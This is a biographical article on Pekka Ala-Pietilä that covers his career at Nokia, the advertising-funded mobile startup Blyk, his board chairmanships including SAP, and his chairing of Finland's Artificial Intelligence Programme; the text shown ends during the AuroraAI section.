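# Pekka Ala-Pietilä: from Nokia president to chair of the EU's AI expert group

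## Education and career at Nokia, 1978–2006

Pekka Ala-Pietilä (born 13 January 1957) is a Finnish business executive. He was president of the phone maker Nokia from 1999 to 2005, later co-founded the mobile startup Blyk, and has chaired the boards of several companies. He also chaired two groups that advised public authorities on AI: Finland's Artificial Intelligence Programme from 2017 to 2019 and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence from 2018 to 2020. When he took these roles, he had a degree in international marketing and two decades of experience at Nokia, but no background in AI research.

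The powers that come with Ala-Pietilä's titles, "president" and "chair", vary widely between organisations. A president who serves under a chief executive is a senior employee who manages what the chief executive leaves to him, and the board can remove him. The chair of a board of directors leads the body above the managers. According to the company's *Business Review 1999*, Nokia's directors confirmed strategy, decided on major investments, appointed the chief executive and the president, and set their pay. But a chair is one of several directors and normally leaves the daily running of the company to others. German and Dutch companies separate these roles more sharply. Their supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers but does not run the business, so its chair has considerable influence over who leads the firm and much less over its daily operations. The chair of an advisory group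 has the weakest formal position. He can shape the agenda and the wording of the advice, but whoever requested it can ignore it.

At Nokia, Ala-Pietilä served as president under Jorma Ollila but was never chief executive himself. Ollila held that post from 1992 until June 2006, throughout Ala-Pietilä's time in the company's top management.

### From a research project into Nokia

Ala-Pietilä entered the Helsinki School of Economics in 1978. He had also considered law and limnology (the study of lakes) but chose economics for its breadth, according to Aalto University's *Pekka Ala-Pietilä is the School of Business Alumnus of the Year 2020* (2020). He majored in international marketing. In his last two years he also worked at the school as a researcher on FIBO (Finland's International Business Operations), a project that Professor Reijo Luostarinen had founded and led. His master's thesis from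 that project was on the information systems of Finnish companies that were growing abroad. This research led to his first job at Nokia, in the information systems unit.

When he received an award from FIBO, his old school, he credited it with teaching him to analyse problems that have no ready solution. Such praise is customary on these occasions, but his studies also had a concrete link to his career. He wrote his thesis on company information systems and then took a post in a company's information systems unit.

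The sources disagree on a few details of his education. Aalto University dates his degree to 1984, while *Dr. h.c. Pekka Ala-Pietilae*, a biography from SAP, the German software company whose supervisory board he first joined in 2002, gives 1985. The sources also differ on which universities awarded his honorary doctorates, the "Dr. h.c." in that title. SAP lists one in technology from the University of Tampere (1995) and one in economics from the Helsinki School of Economics (2001), while other biographies name Tampere University of Technology and the University of Helsinki. Given the subject, Tampere University of Technology seems more likely for the technology doctorate.

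Nokia then made rubber boots, tyres, cables and toilet paper, and was not an obvious choice for an ambitious business graduate. Mikko Kosonen, who joined in the 1980s and later became head of strategy, said in *How Nokia changed the world* (Fisher, 2025) that his classmates teased him for going there.

Ala-Pietilä joined Nokia in 1984, according to the dates in the company's *Business Review 1998*. He became vice president for strategic planning at Nokia Mobile Phones, the handset division, in 1990 and vice president for product marketing in 1991. When Ollila, who was running the division, became Nokia's chief executive in 1992, Ala-Pietilä, then 35, succeeded him as its head. The same year he joined the Group Executive Board, which was Nokia's committee of top managers, not its board of directors.

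### The phone business, 1992–1998

Mobile phones were a modest part of Nokia's business when Ala-Pietilä took charge of them. The Register's *Finns, roamers, Nokia* puts phone revenue at 1.1 billion Finnish markka, out of total sales of 6 billion, when Ollila became chief executive. Both figures look too low for a full year and may cover only part of one, so they are poorly suited to calculating growth. The proportion, a bit under a fifth, is probably more useful.

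The later figures are more reliable. Nokia's *Annual Report 1997* covers his last full year in the job, and the next year's review covers 1998, when he handed over the division.

| Nokia Mobile Phones | Net sales (million markka) | Operating profit (million markka) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 21,579 | 1,431 | 6.6% |
| 1997 | 27,643 | 3,837 | 13.9% |
| 1998 | 47,984 | 9,158 | 19.1% |

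Sales in 1997 were about 5.2 billion dollars at the year-end exchange rate, and phones now brought in about half of the company's revenue. By its own count, Nokia sold 21.3 million phones that year and had over 21 per cent of the world market. The research firm Dataquest put Nokia's 1997 share slightly lower, at 19.1 per cent. Its figures, reported in CNNfn's *Nokia overtakes Motorola* (1999), showed the share rising to 22.9 per cent in 1998, when Nokia passed the American company Motorola to become the world's largest phone maker.

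Ala-Pietilä shares the credit for Nokia's success in 1998, when it overtook its rival, with Matti Alahuhta, who had been running the network business and took over the phones during that year. Nokia had launched the 6100 series, its new generation of handsets, in 1997 under Ala-Pietilä. The evidence doesn't allow a much more precise division of the credit.

The margins also make his record look slightly better than it was, because they are measured from 1996, a bad year. In late 1995 the division had run into a serious supply crisis. *Nokia Mobile Phones (A)* (Heikkilä, Vollmann and Cordon, 1998), a teaching case from the Swiss business school IMD, reports that unit sales had been growing by up to 100 per cent a year and that managers had concentrated on buying enough parts to keep five plants busy. When semiconductor deliveries slipped, assembly lines stopped for lack of chips while stocks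 of every other component piled up. Part prices were falling by 20 to 25 per cent a year, so Nokia was holding stock worth less than it had paid. The company had also overestimated how fast American operators would switch from analogue to digital networks, which left it with unsold digital handsets.

On 14 December 1995 Nokia warned investors that profits might suffer, and its share price fell 28 per cent within five days. By the time it issued a second warning in February 1996, the shares had lost more than half their September 1995 value. Heikkilä and colleagues blame shortcomings in logistics more than outside conditions, which makes this a management failure in the division Ala-Pietilä led.

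To fix the problem, the division set up five teams, one for each group of components or equipment, to cut stocks and find the right suppliers. Each team had members from purchasing, research, the factories, finance and legal affairs. The division also decided which purchasing to handle globally and which to leave to the regions. The case does not mention Ala-Pietilä. The manager it quotes is Pertti Korhonen, the vice president for logistics, whom the 1997 annual report lists among Ala-Pietilä's subordinates. It would be odd to blame Ala-Pietilä, as president, for the crisis without also crediting him with the recovery, but neither can be traced to him personally.

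The clearest personal credit anyone gives Ala-Pietilä for Nokia's successes is for a forecast. Kosonen remembers a meeting in London in the early 1990s at which Ala-Pietilä told investors that around a quarter of the world would own a mobile phone by 2000. "He was not taken seriously," Kosonen told Fisher. Most people still thought of the mobile phone as a tool for police and other professionals. According to Kosonen, Nokia's competitors treated handsets and network equipment as one business, but Ala-Pietilä's view of the phone as a consumer product led Nokia to separate them and to spend early on brand and design.

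Kosonen is a friend speaking some thirty years later, and the number was much too high. A quarter of the world in 2000 would have been about 1.5 billion people. Nokia estimated 306 million subscribers at the end of 1998, and the total reached roughly two billion only around 2005. Still, the mid-1990s experts cited by Heikkilä and colleagues expected 350 million by the end of 2000, when the industry had already passed 80 million. If Kosonen remembers correctly, Ala-Pietilä got the date wrong but foresaw the kind of market it would be, which matters more when deciding what sort of phones to make.

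Most accounts credit Ollila with the big decisions. In *Making the Call*, a profile for Time magazine, Buechner (2000) credits Ollila, then head of the phone division, with backing GSM, the digital network standard that came to cover more than half of the wireless world. Ala-Pietilä did strategic planning in that division in 1990 and 1991 and may well have contributed to the decision, but Buechner does not mention him. The Register likewise describes staking the company on mobile phones as Ollila's plan, which was so risky that the directors recorded their caution and asked for a backup plan.

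Buechner also names the 2100 series of 1994, a curvy phone with changeable face plates, as Nokia's breakthrough product. An analyst in the same article praises Nokia for being first to see that teenagers, bargain hunters and business people would want different models. Both the phone and this insight date from Ala-Pietilä's years, and the insight sounds like the work of someone trained in marketing. But he had strong lieutenants. By 1997 Yrjö Neuvo ran product creation and Anssi Vanjoki ran Europe and Africa, and the division handled product specification, marketing and production region by region. Nokia's phones of the 1990s were a team's work, so Ala-Pietilä has a fair claim to the results as president but a much weaker claim to any particular idea.

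### Ollila's rotation and the president's job

In 1998 Ala-Pietilä moved from Nokia's largest business to one of its smallest. The move followed company policy, though at many other companies it would have been a demotion. Ollila regularly swapped the responsibilities of his four senior executives, as IndustryWeek's *CEO Of The Year* (2000) describes, and none of them had kept the same job since 1992.

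All four executives changed jobs in the 1998 reshuffle. Alahuhta moved from networks to phones, Sari Baldauf moved from the Asia-Pacific region to networks, and Olli-Pekka Kallasvuo returned from running the Americas to become chief financial officer. Ala-Pietilä became deputy to the chief executive and head of Nokia Communications Products, which made digital television receivers, computer monitors and battery chargers. He also took charge of the Nokia Ventures Organization, a unit for exploring new businesses, with a Silicon Valley fund that invested in startups. Ollila told IndustryWeek that rotating executives was a way of staying flexible. Whether or not he intended it, the practice also kept executives from running one division long enough to gain permanent control of it.

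Ala-Pietilä became president of Nokia in spring 1999, succeeding Ollila, who had been both president and chief executive. On 17 March, Casimir Ehrnrooth stepped down as chairman of the board, and the directors elected Ollila to replace him. Ollila stayed on as chief executive.

The scope of the job is less clear than its date. Ala-Pietilä signed the 1999 letter to shareholders jointly with Ollila, who had signed alone the year before. He continued to head Communications Products, while the phone and network businesses had their own presidents, Alahuhta and Baldauf. Ollila was one of the nine members of the board of directors in 1999, but Ala-Pietilä was not.

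Pay and share options suggest that Ala-Pietilä, as president, ranked well below Ollila, the chief executive, and slightly above Alahuhta and Baldauf, who headed the two main divisions. For 1999 Nokia paid Ollila 1,106,000 euros and Ala-Pietilä 607,000, including bonuses. In early 2000 Ollila held options on 1,252,000 shares, Ala-Pietilä on 556,000, and Alahuhta and Baldauf on 476,000 each.

A change in 2005 supports the same conclusion. Evertiq's *Kai Öistämö to head Mobile Phones business group* (2005) reported that when Kallasvuo succeeded Ala-Pietilä as president, Nokia also made Kallasvuo chief operating officer, and the heads of the business groups began to report to him. Tech Monitor called Ala-Pietilä chief operating officer too, but Nokia's own announcement called him only president. If Nokia had to add an operating title to make its president the operating head, Ala-Pietilä's presidency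 was probably closer to a deputy's post, with new businesses and some corporate duties attached. This is an inference from titles, which changed often at Nokia.

Ollila's way of working left limited room for a strong second-in-command. In *Kingdom of Nokia*, a critical history, the former business journalist Lindén (2021) describes a chief executive who "mostly resembled a dictator" and was feared inside and outside the company. Buechner, writing at the height of the boom, had found a culture free of politics and large egos. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but they cover different periods, and Lindén was writing after Nokia's decline. Even an admirer, Göran Lindahl, then head of the engineering group ABB, told IndustryWeek that Ollila let his team argue its way towards a view and then made the decision himself.

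In 1999 Nokia's sales rose 48 per cent to 19.8 billion euros, and its market value more than tripled to 209 billion euros. Nokia's *Final Results* (2001) show sales of 30.4 billion euros for 2000 and an operating profit of 5.8 billion, the highest in its history up to then. By 2005 net sales had fallen over three years, according to *Changing the guard at Nokia*, an article on Finland Abroad, the website of Finland's diplomatic missions. The Register's *Nokia and Ollila's legacy* (2005) adds that Nokia slipped in 2003 because it missed the fashion for folding phones, and that it was losing ground in the United States. None of these accounts ties the rise or the decline to Ala-Pietilä. He no longer ran the phone business, so he probably deserves little of the credit or blame.

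Nokia's presidency gave Ala-Pietilä public standing, which mattered a great deal in Finland. Lindén argues that for about fifteen years the country's politicians, civil servants and journalists were ready to serve Nokia's interests, and that the company financed election campaigns and even drafted a law to suit itself. As late as 2008, Nokia paid almost a quarter of all Finnish corporation tax. A former president of the company was a national figure, regardless of how much he had decided there. This helps explain why a Finnish minister later thought of him for a programme on AI.

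### The succession of August 2005

On 1 August 2005 Nokia announced that Kallasvuo would become president and chief operating officer on 1 October 2005 and succeed Ollila as chief executive on 1 June 2006 (Nokia, 2005). Ollila would stay as non-executive chairman. Ala-Pietilä would give up the presidency on 1 October, serve as an adviser for four months, and leave the company on 1 February 2006. The reason given was that he wished "to pursue personal interests". In a statement he said that after more than two decades "it is a time for a change".

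Finland Abroad reports that Ala-Pietilä had been the favourite to succeed Ollila, but admitted in an unusually frank statement that he did not have enough drive to lead a company of Nokia's stature. This is an English paraphrase, so "drive" may not be his exact word. The Register gives a consistent account, reporting that Ollila insisted to the Finnish press that Ala-Pietilä had not wanted the chief executive's job. Ollila was in a position to know, since the same article calls Ala-Pietilä his "chief confidant".

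It is unclear whether Ala-Pietilä withdrew or the board passed him over. The case for withdrawal rests on the word of two men who both had reasons to prefer that version, since it spared the losing candidate's pride and kept the handover smooth. Companies cite "personal interests" so routinely that the phrase is not evidence either way. According to the Associated Press report *Nokia names Olli-Pekka Kallasvuo as new CEO* (News On 6, 2005), Ollila said at the press conference that the board had reviewed several internal candidates and thought so well of them that it saw no need to look outside. He did not name the others.

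Still, Ala-Pietilä's reported admission that he lacked the appetite for the job carries some weight, because a defeated candidate trying to save face would not usually volunteer it. He would talk about new challenges, as Nokia's vice chairman did on his behalf that day. On balance, it seems more likely that Ala-Pietilä withdrew, or at least made it clear that he would not fight for the post.

He may not have been much of a favourite by then, either. Tech Monitor reported that people had long seen Kallasvuo as Ollila's chosen heir, since both men had risen through finance and then the phone division. Ollila's rotation of executives had contributed to this. *Nokia rings changes in major board reshuffle*, in The Independent, covered a later round in which Kallasvuo moved from finance to the head of Mobile Phones and Alahuhta moved from phones to strategy. When the board made its choice, Kallasvuo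 was running the company's best-performing division, which Ala-Pietilä had last run seven years before. Ala-Pietilä could plausibly have been the favourite in 1999 and an outsider by 2005, which would make both reports accurate for their time.

His departure was also part of the break-up of the group that ran Nokia from 1992, which Finnish journalists had nicknamed the "dream team": Ollila, Alahuhta, Ala-Pietilä, Baldauf and Kallasvuo. Baldauf had left around the start of 2005, and Alahuhta had gone to run the lift maker Kone. After Ala-Pietilä left, only Kallasvuo remained of Ollila's four lieutenants. Ala-Pietilä was 49 and, like the others, a multimillionaire from stock options. He co-founded Blyk within the year.

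## The startup Blyk and company boards, 2002–2026

Ala-Pietilä founded the mobile company Blyk in 2006 with the advertising executive Antti Öhrling and ran it until 2011. It was the first business he led as chief executive. His own decisions are easier to see at Blyk than elsewhere in his career, because at Nokia he had worked under Ollila, and on his later boards he oversaw managers instead of being one.

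### Free calls in exchange for advertising

Blyk aimed to pay for young people's phone use with advertising. It was a virtual operator, a company that sells mobile service over a rented network, which in Britain was Orange's. Blyk was Finnish but launched in Britain, on 24 September 2007, because Britain was Europe's largest advertising market.

TechRadar's *Blyk*, a report from the launch, describes how the service worked. Members had to be aged 16 to 24 and get an invitation, either from a friend or by texting a keyword to the company. After they filled in an online profile about their hobbies and shopping habits, Blyk posted them a SIM card that worked in any phone able to receive picture messages. They then received up to six advertising messages a day as surveys, invitations or video clips. A young woman interested in fashion might get a question about which celebrity outfits she liked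 and, after a few replies, a discount offer. Replying was free, and members could ignore the messages without penalty.

In return, members got 217 texts and 43 minutes of domestic calls each month, with no contract and no bill. Beyond that, texts cost 10p each and calls 15p a minute. The unusual figures came from research into how young people used their phones and how many adverts they would tolerate.

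Blyk's member profiles attracted advertisers. Blyk learned more about a member from each reply, so it could target the next message better. More than 40 brands had signed up by the launch, including Coca-Cola, L'Oréal and Xbox. In his launch statement, carried by Comms Business, Ala-Pietilä said that as many as 4.5 million young Britons could stop paying phone bills. This was the size of his target market, but the goal for the first year was only 100,000 members.

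Blyk also chose to own much of its technology. It rented the network but built the systems that dealt with customers. Ala-Pietilä said at the launch that this had taken "some pretty heavy lifting" but gave the company control. Two years later he cited this duplicate infrastructure as a reason for giving up the model.

### Membership, money and response rates

Blyk gained members faster than planned. It reached 100,000 in six months, according to Fierce Network's *Blyk mobile service off to a fast start* (2008), and 200,000 just before its first anniversary. *Children of the revolution* (2008), an article on the trade site Telecoms.com, pointed out that a low target is easy to beat and that 200,000 was under three per cent of Britain's 7.26 million people in the age group. Leif Fågelstedt, Blyk's chief operating officer, replied that Blyk was a medium first and a phone company second, so it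 should be compared with a men's magazine such as FHM.

Blyk measured its own response rates and claimed an average of 29 per cent in spring 2008 and 25 per cent that autumn. Ala-Pietilä compared this with three to six per cent for mobile adverts sent without a profile, and 0.01 per cent for radio. He also said that sales campaigns returned £10 for every £1 an advertiser spent. But Blyk's members had volunteered to receive adverts and could answer them for free, so radio is a poor comparison, and a response could be a reply to a survey rather than a purchase. The company would not disclose how many members left, and its own research found that a fair number used Blyk as a second account.

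Even on these figures, Blyk's finances look tight. Blyk put an advertiser's cost at about 50p per response. With a quarter of recipients responding, each message would bring in about 12.5p, and six a day for a month would bring in £22.50 per member. The free allowance was worth about £28 at the prices Blyk charged for extra use. This suggests that Blyk had to sell a large share of its advertising slots every month to cover its network, technology and staff. It doesn't prove that the model lost money, because Blyk surely paid Orange less than £28 and many members would not have used their full allowance.

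Investors funded Blyk in the meantime. The Paris firm Sofinnova Partners invested in a first round in 2006 and Goldman Sachs in a second in January 2008, according to Advanced Television's *Blyk raises E40m* (2008). In November 2008, the existing investors put in another 40 million euros. Rikke (2008), in *FINLAND*, names them as Sofinnova, Goldman Sachs, the investment company IFIC and some private individuals. Raising that much two months after Lehman Brothers collapsed was an achievement, and Ala-Pietilä's name probably helped. But Blyk announced layoffs at the same time, as ArcticStartup noted, and Ala-Pietilä said the company had "taken decisive steps to cut costs".

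### The closure of the British service

Blyk changed its strategy when it received the November funding, and planned to enter new countries as a partner to existing operators. In February 2009 its own British service stopped accepting new members because advertising revenue was falling, according to the trade report *Blyk in talks with Orange over first partnership deal* (2009). Blyk also shelved plans for virtual operators in Belgium and the Netherlands, and replaced the free texts and minutes with a £15 credit, worth roughly half as much at its own prices. On 27 July it announced that it would close the British service, and on 26 August it switched off some 200,000 SIM cards.

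Ala-Pietilä explained to Hibberd (2009), in *Blyk repositions as managed service provider*, that running a virtual operator was "resource intensive and time-consuming" because Blyk had to build telecoms infrastructure that its partners already owned. He said Blyk could reach a mass audience much sooner by working through those partners. He argued that Blyk had needed to run its own service first to learn the business, and he did not accept that its experience had shown advertising-funded phone service to be unworkable.

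Outsiders explained Blyk's failure more bluntly. The Register's *Blyk goes bye-bye* (2009) reported that the company had run out of advertisers, and argued that people who won't pay for a phone service are not the customers advertisers most want. According to Hibberd, Blyk failed because it lacked the reach that advertisers could buy in established media and because the free allowance that advertising could fund was too small.

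These explanations partly overlap, since a small audience attracts few advertisers and leaves little money for growth. The recession clearly hurt too. But Ala-Pietilä's version omits the fall in revenue, which is hard to overlook. If slow growth had been the main problem, Blyk would hardly have turned new members away for six months.

Orange's plans also count against the original idea. As Blyk's host, Orange probably knew Blyk's performance better than any other outsider, and it wanted to keep working with the company. It took over the targeted messages but did not build its new service around free phone use or limit the service to young people. Orange evidently valued Blyk's advertising technology more than its way of paying for calls.

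### Partnerships in Britain, the Netherlands and India

The partnership's first product was Orange Shots, an advertising service for Orange's own customers, which launched commercially on 1 February 2010. Blyk helped design the campaigns and ran the technology, and in 2011 it also took over advertising sales.

Blyk tried its old model again in the Netherlands. *Blyk resurrects consumer offering* (2010) describes a service on Vodafone's network that gave people aged 16 to 29 1,000 texts a month and 1,000 minutes of calls to other Blyk members, in return for receiving adverts by picture message. Nike and McDonald's were among the first advertisers. Blyk hedged by also offering advertising services in the country. A year earlier Ala-Pietilä had said that the concept was sound, and the Dutch launch suggests that he meant it. But the service did not last long, and by June 2012 Blyk no longer mentioned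 the Netherlands when describing its partnerships.

Blyk served a different purpose in India, a larger market, where the operator Aircel used it mainly to stop customers leaving. The service launched in November 2010 and sent young customers entertainment, sport and lifestyle content along with adverts. Aircel's chief operating officer, Gurdeep Singh, told Hibberd, in *The fountain of youth*, that Aircel kept just over 60 per cent of new customers after 90 days, but 89 per cent of those who used Blyk. Customers who signed up for extra messages from their operator were probably more likely to stay anyway, so the gap is weaker evidence of Blyk's effect than Singh implied.

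The membership figures for India are also puzzling. In March 2011 Singh counted about 300,000 users, with 25,000 more joining each month. That pace would have brought the total to about half a million by November, but exchange4media's *Blyk on Aircel celebrates 1st anniv with over 1.5 mn members* (2011) gives 1.68 million. Aircel was extending the service from 20 cities to a planned 100, which may explain part of the jump, and a change in who counted as a member could explain the rest.

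Blyk raised 17 million euros more in 2010, in a round led by the venture capital firm Nexit. Ala-Pietilä stepped down as chief executive in 2011 but stayed on as chairman. His successor, Eric Kip, had joined in 2009 and run the Dutch business. Virki reported in *Mobile ad firm Blyk names insider Eric Kip as CEO* that the company then claimed more than a million clients each in Britain and India. Öhrling left that December. Blyk (2012) still reported about four million subscribers across its partners in June 2012, but what happened to it after that is unclear. Under Ala-Pietilä, the company had found that young people wanted free phone service and that several operators were willing to use its technology, but it never showed that advertising could pay for the calls.

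### SAP: from board member to chair

Ala-Pietilä joined SAP's supervisory board in 2002, while he was president of Nokia, and stayed until 2021. He was still on the board while he worked as an adviser on AI, and critics later objected to this overlap.

Ala-Pietilä came back to SAP in 2024 because the company's first plan for replacing its chairman had failed. Hasso Plattner, a co-founder who had chaired the supervisory board since 2003, was due to leave in May 2024 and had chosen Punit Renjen, a former head of the consulting firm Deloitte, to succeed him. Shareholders elected Renjen to the board in 2023 with 99.21 per cent of the vote, and Plattner told the newspaper Handelsblatt that he could not have found a better candidate, as quoted in E3 Magazine's *SAP and Punit Renjen Have Mutually Agreed to Part Ways* (2024).

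In February 2024, three months before the handover, SAP announced that it and Renjen were parting ways. SAP cited "a difference in perspective on the role" of the chair and nominated Ala-Pietilä instead.

SAP did not say what the difference was. Plattner praised the new candidate, Ala-Pietilä, for his grasp of "the intricacies of European SE governance" (an SE is a public company formed under EU law), called his approach "well-measured" and described him as "a steadfast ally". These qualities suit a chair who knows the limits of a supervisory board. Renjen may therefore have wanted a more active part in running SAP than Plattner or the board would accept, but this is a guess from the wording of a press release.

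With three months to go, SAP needed someone who already knew the company, and Ala-Pietilä had spent 19 years on its board. The drawback was that he was close to Plattner, whom he was replacing. Plattner had led the board for most of those years and was staying on as an adviser to the company.

SAP's shareholders elected Ala-Pietilä to the supervisory board on 15 May 2024 with 95.50 per cent of the vote (SAP, 2024), and the board then made him chair. His share was lower than Renjen's a year earlier, but three sitting members who stood for re-election that day received less, between 89.82 and 93.39 per cent, so the vote shows no particular resistance to him.

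His first term was only two years. He stood again in May 2026, and SAP's *Annual General Meeting of Shareholders 2026* (2026) records that all resolutions passed. Quartr's *SAP (SAP) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) reports that shareholders also elected René Obermann, a former chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, who is to take over as chair in 2027. The short first term and the named successor suggest that Ala-Pietilä's job was partly to manage the handover from SAP's founder to a longer-term chair. He probably had a say in choosing Obermann, since he heads the board's nomination committee.

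SAP held that meeting online, though some shareholders wanted to meet in person. In his letter to them, Ala-Pietilä (2026) maintained that an online meeting preserved all their rights, but announced that the 2027 meeting would be in person.

A more serious worry for shareholders was SAP's share price, which fell 13 per cent in 2025 and more than 25 per cent further in 2026 before the meeting, despite strong results. Quartr attributes this to doubts about what AI would do to the software business. The supervisory board's main task here is to choose the executives who have to address those doubts, and that task has grown in Ala-Pietilä's last months as chair. In November 2026 SAP (2026) announced that Thomas Saueressig, the executive in charge of customers, would leave, and that the supervisory board had begun looking for his successor. Another executive, Muhammad Alam, had already decided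 not to renew his contract in 2027.

### Finnish companies and current posts

Ala-Pietilä's longest chairmanships were at two Finnish companies, the packaging maker Huhtamäki and the media and education company Sanoma. He joined Huhtamäki's board in April 2012 and chaired it from 2013 until April 2024, the month before he became chair at SAP. At Sanoma he was vice-chairman from 2014 and chairman from 2016 to 2026.

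Neither company has a separate supervisory board, so as chair he was more directly involved in strategy there than at SAP. Huhtamaki classed him as independent of the company and its large shareholders, and he also sat on its human resources committee. His long tenures show that shareholders were content to keep him, but they are weak evidence of how much he influenced the boards' decisions.

Ala-Pietilä was also a director of the engineering consultancy Pöyry from 2006 to 2017 and chaired Solidium, which manages the Finnish state's shareholdings, from 2011 to 2015. He chaired the Danish IT company Netcompany until 2019, though biographies differ on whether he started in 2017 or 2018. Since 2021 he has chaired the supervisory board of HERE Technologies, a Dutch maps and location data company, and been a director of the Climate Leadership Coalition, a Finnish association.

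For part of 2018, Ala-Pietilä chaired Huhtamäki, Sanoma, Netcompany, Finland's AI Programme and the EU expert group, and sat on SAP's board. Chairing is part-time work and he had no executive job, but none of the five can have had his full attention. These appointments also show that by then people wanted him to run meetings of senior people who did not work for him.

As of December 2026, he chairs the supervisory boards of SAP and HERE Technologies and the board of Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, where he started in 2026. SAP has also listed him as chair of Sanoma in a biography that mentions Sitra, but HERE Technologies' *Mr. Pekka Ala-Pietilä* gives 2026 as the end of his Sanoma role. Once Obermann takes over at SAP, Sitra will be his most prominent remaining position.

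## Chairing Finland's Artificial Intelligence Programme, 2017–2019

On 18 May 2017 Mika Lintilä, Finland's minister of economic affairs, announced that he wanted Finland to become a leader in applying AI. He appointed a steering group to propose a national programme and named Pekka Ala-Pietilä as its chair. The group's mandate ran until the government's term ended in spring 2019, according to the OECD's record of the programme. The group could make proposals and bring people together, but ministers and parliament still decided on laws and budgets.

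### The appointment

Computer Weekly's *Finnish government backs national AI development strategy* called the choice of Ala-Pietilä significant. It cited his background in technology, his high status in Finland, which he owed partly to Nokia, and his work on private and state-run expert groups that advised startups on products and funding. The article did not attribute these reasons to Lintilä, and it wrongly described Ala-Pietilä as a former chief executive of Nokia.

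According to DG Trésor, the French treasury, Finnish authorities often stressed the economic potential of AI because they wanted new leading industries after Nokia, where Ala-Pietilä had been president, lost market share.

None of these reasons involves knowledge of AI, which the group got from other members, such as Samuel Kaski, a professor at Aalto University. Ahlgren's *Academy Professor Samuel Kaski takes part in shaping Finland's AI future* (2017) announced his appointment that month. But the programme was more about using AI than inventing it. *Finland eyes AI for economic growth* (2017), a notice from the Icelandic research institute IIIM, describes the aim as making AI and robotics the key to success for Finnish companies. For that purpose, a chair whom company directors knew and trusted was probably more useful than another researcher.

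### A network of networks

Most of the steering group's ten members came from business. The deputy chair was Ilona Lundström, a director general at the economic affairs ministry. The programme's final report, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (2019), lists four sub-groups under them:

- expertise and innovations, under Mika Vehviläinen of the cargo machinery maker Cargotec
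- data and the platform economy, under Kimmo Alkio of the IT company Tieto
- the transformation of society and work, under Osmo Soininvaara of Aalto University
- ethics, under Meeri Haataja of the startup Saidot

The preface to the same report counts five sub-groups because it includes DigiNYT, which had followed the digitalisation of government since 2013. In all, more than 100 experts took part. As well as chairing the programme, Ala-Pietilä was an ordinary member of DigiNYT and the data sub-group.

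He and Lundström called this arrangement a "network of networks". The sub-groups brought in people who already ran AI projects instead of building a new agency. They surveyed the work under way, looked for gaps, and tried to find an organisation willing to fill each one. Vehviläinen's sub-group, for example, brought together 15 "ecosystems", alliances of companies and research bodies in fields such as healthcare, energy and shipping. People from more than 100 organisations took part, and they found that the difficulties of applying AI were much the same in every industry.

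The steering group warned against controlling the parts of such a network too tightly, and it had little power to do so, since most of the participants did not work for it. The method suited a chair with good contacts and no formal authority, but it makes the results hard to attribute to the programme, because many of the participants would have been working on AI anyway.

Kalle Kantola of the state research centre VTT, who worked in the programme's secretariat, told Computer Weekly that the aim was to get things moving rather than write "some long, boring report". Several of the programme's proposals were in operation by the time the 133-page final report was published.

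### From eight key actions to eleven

The steering group published its first report, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), on 23 October 2017, five months after its appointment. It set out eight "key actions":

1. make companies more competitive through AI
2. use data in all sectors
3. make AI quicker and easier to adopt
4. secure top-level expertise and attract experts
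5. decide and invest boldly
6. make Finland's public services the best in the world
7. find new ways for the public and private sectors to cooperate
8. make Finland a forerunner in AI

Several of these are goals that are hard to disagree with. The more specific proposals were more useful, and included an accelerator to help companies adopt AI, a centre of excellence for research, a master's degree in AI, and Aurora, a digital assistant for citizens.

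The first report left questions about work, ethics and security open. In the preface, Ala-Pietilä and Lundström called AI's effect on work and society the most significant of these and promised recommendations by August 2018. Soininvaara's sub-group delivered Koski and Husso's *Tekoälyajan työ* (2018) ("Work in the age of AI") early, on 20 June.

The sub-group expected AI to replace relatively few jobs in Finland. By its figures, about 9 per cent of Finnish jobs in 2015 consisted of routine tasks that were easy to automate, compared with about 30 per cent in Germany. But it expected AI to change almost every job, so its main recommendation was to reform adult education. Employees would have a right to about one week of paid study a year, and the state would look into giving every working-age Finn a learning voucher or account. The members, who included both trade unions and employers' organisations,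 disagreed on whether employers or the state should pay for the teaching.

The final report turned the three open questions into key actions nine to eleven. Its English edition is dated 12 June 2019, but the work was finished earlier. Raskulla's article on the programme's ethics, *Suomen tekoälyohjelman 2017–2019 eettiset ulottuvuudet*, says the report was published on 14 March 2019.

### The accelerator

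The AI accelerator grew out of the data sub-group and opened in August 2018 under Technology Industries of Finland, an industry association. It aimed to help Finnish organisations, which ran many small AI experiments but struggled to put them into everyday use. The accelerator took companies in batches, each with a common theme. Each batch worked with technology suppliers and researchers for six months in three-week sprints, and the companies learned from one another's projects.

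The first batch started in October 2018 and worked on speech technology for Finnish. The telecoms operator Elisa, the publisher Alma Media and the retailer S Group took part as users, along with four technology suppliers. One company wanted to keep its telephone service open outside office hours, and another wanted to let customers buy services by speaking. Two more batches, on recommendation systems and contracts, began in March 2019.

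When the steering group finished its report, the first batch had not yet presented its products, so there were no results to judge. The group conceded that the accelerator could not meet the needs of the whole Finnish business sector on its own, and with three user companies in the first six months, it fell far short of doing so.

### The ethics challenge

Haataja's sub-group launched the ethics challenge in October 2018. It invited companies to write their own ethical principles for AI and published materials to help them. The final report gives the number of participants as 66 in one place and "more than 66" in another, and its list of 11 March 2019 has 67 names, including public bodies such as the tax administration and the city of Espoo.

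Some of the companies that signed were close to the programme, including Saidot, Cargotec and Tieto, as well as Sanoma, which Ala-Pietilä chaired, and SAP, where he sat on the supervisory board. Huhtamäki, the company under which the report lists him, did not sign. Organisers of a voluntary scheme naturally start with the people they know, so these ties are not improper, but they make the total weaker evidence of how far the idea had spread among Finnish companies.

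Just over three months after the launch, the sub-group surveyed the participants. All the companies that replied had started to write principles. However, the report does not give the number of replies, and companies that had done nothing were probably less likely to answer. The challenge left each company to choose its own principles, and the report describes no outside check on whether anyone followed them.

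### AuroraAI

AuroraAI was the most ambitious of the three projects. Authorities usually organise their public services separately, so a person whose life changes may have to deal with several offices that do not share information. AuroraAI was meant to link the services of public bodies, companies and charities in one network and group them around events in people's lives. The Ministry of Finance ran a preliminary study from September 2018 to February 2019, with a budget of one million euros in 2018 for pilots and planning. The pilots covered moving to a place of study, getting established in working life, and the wellbeing of parents and children when family relationships change.

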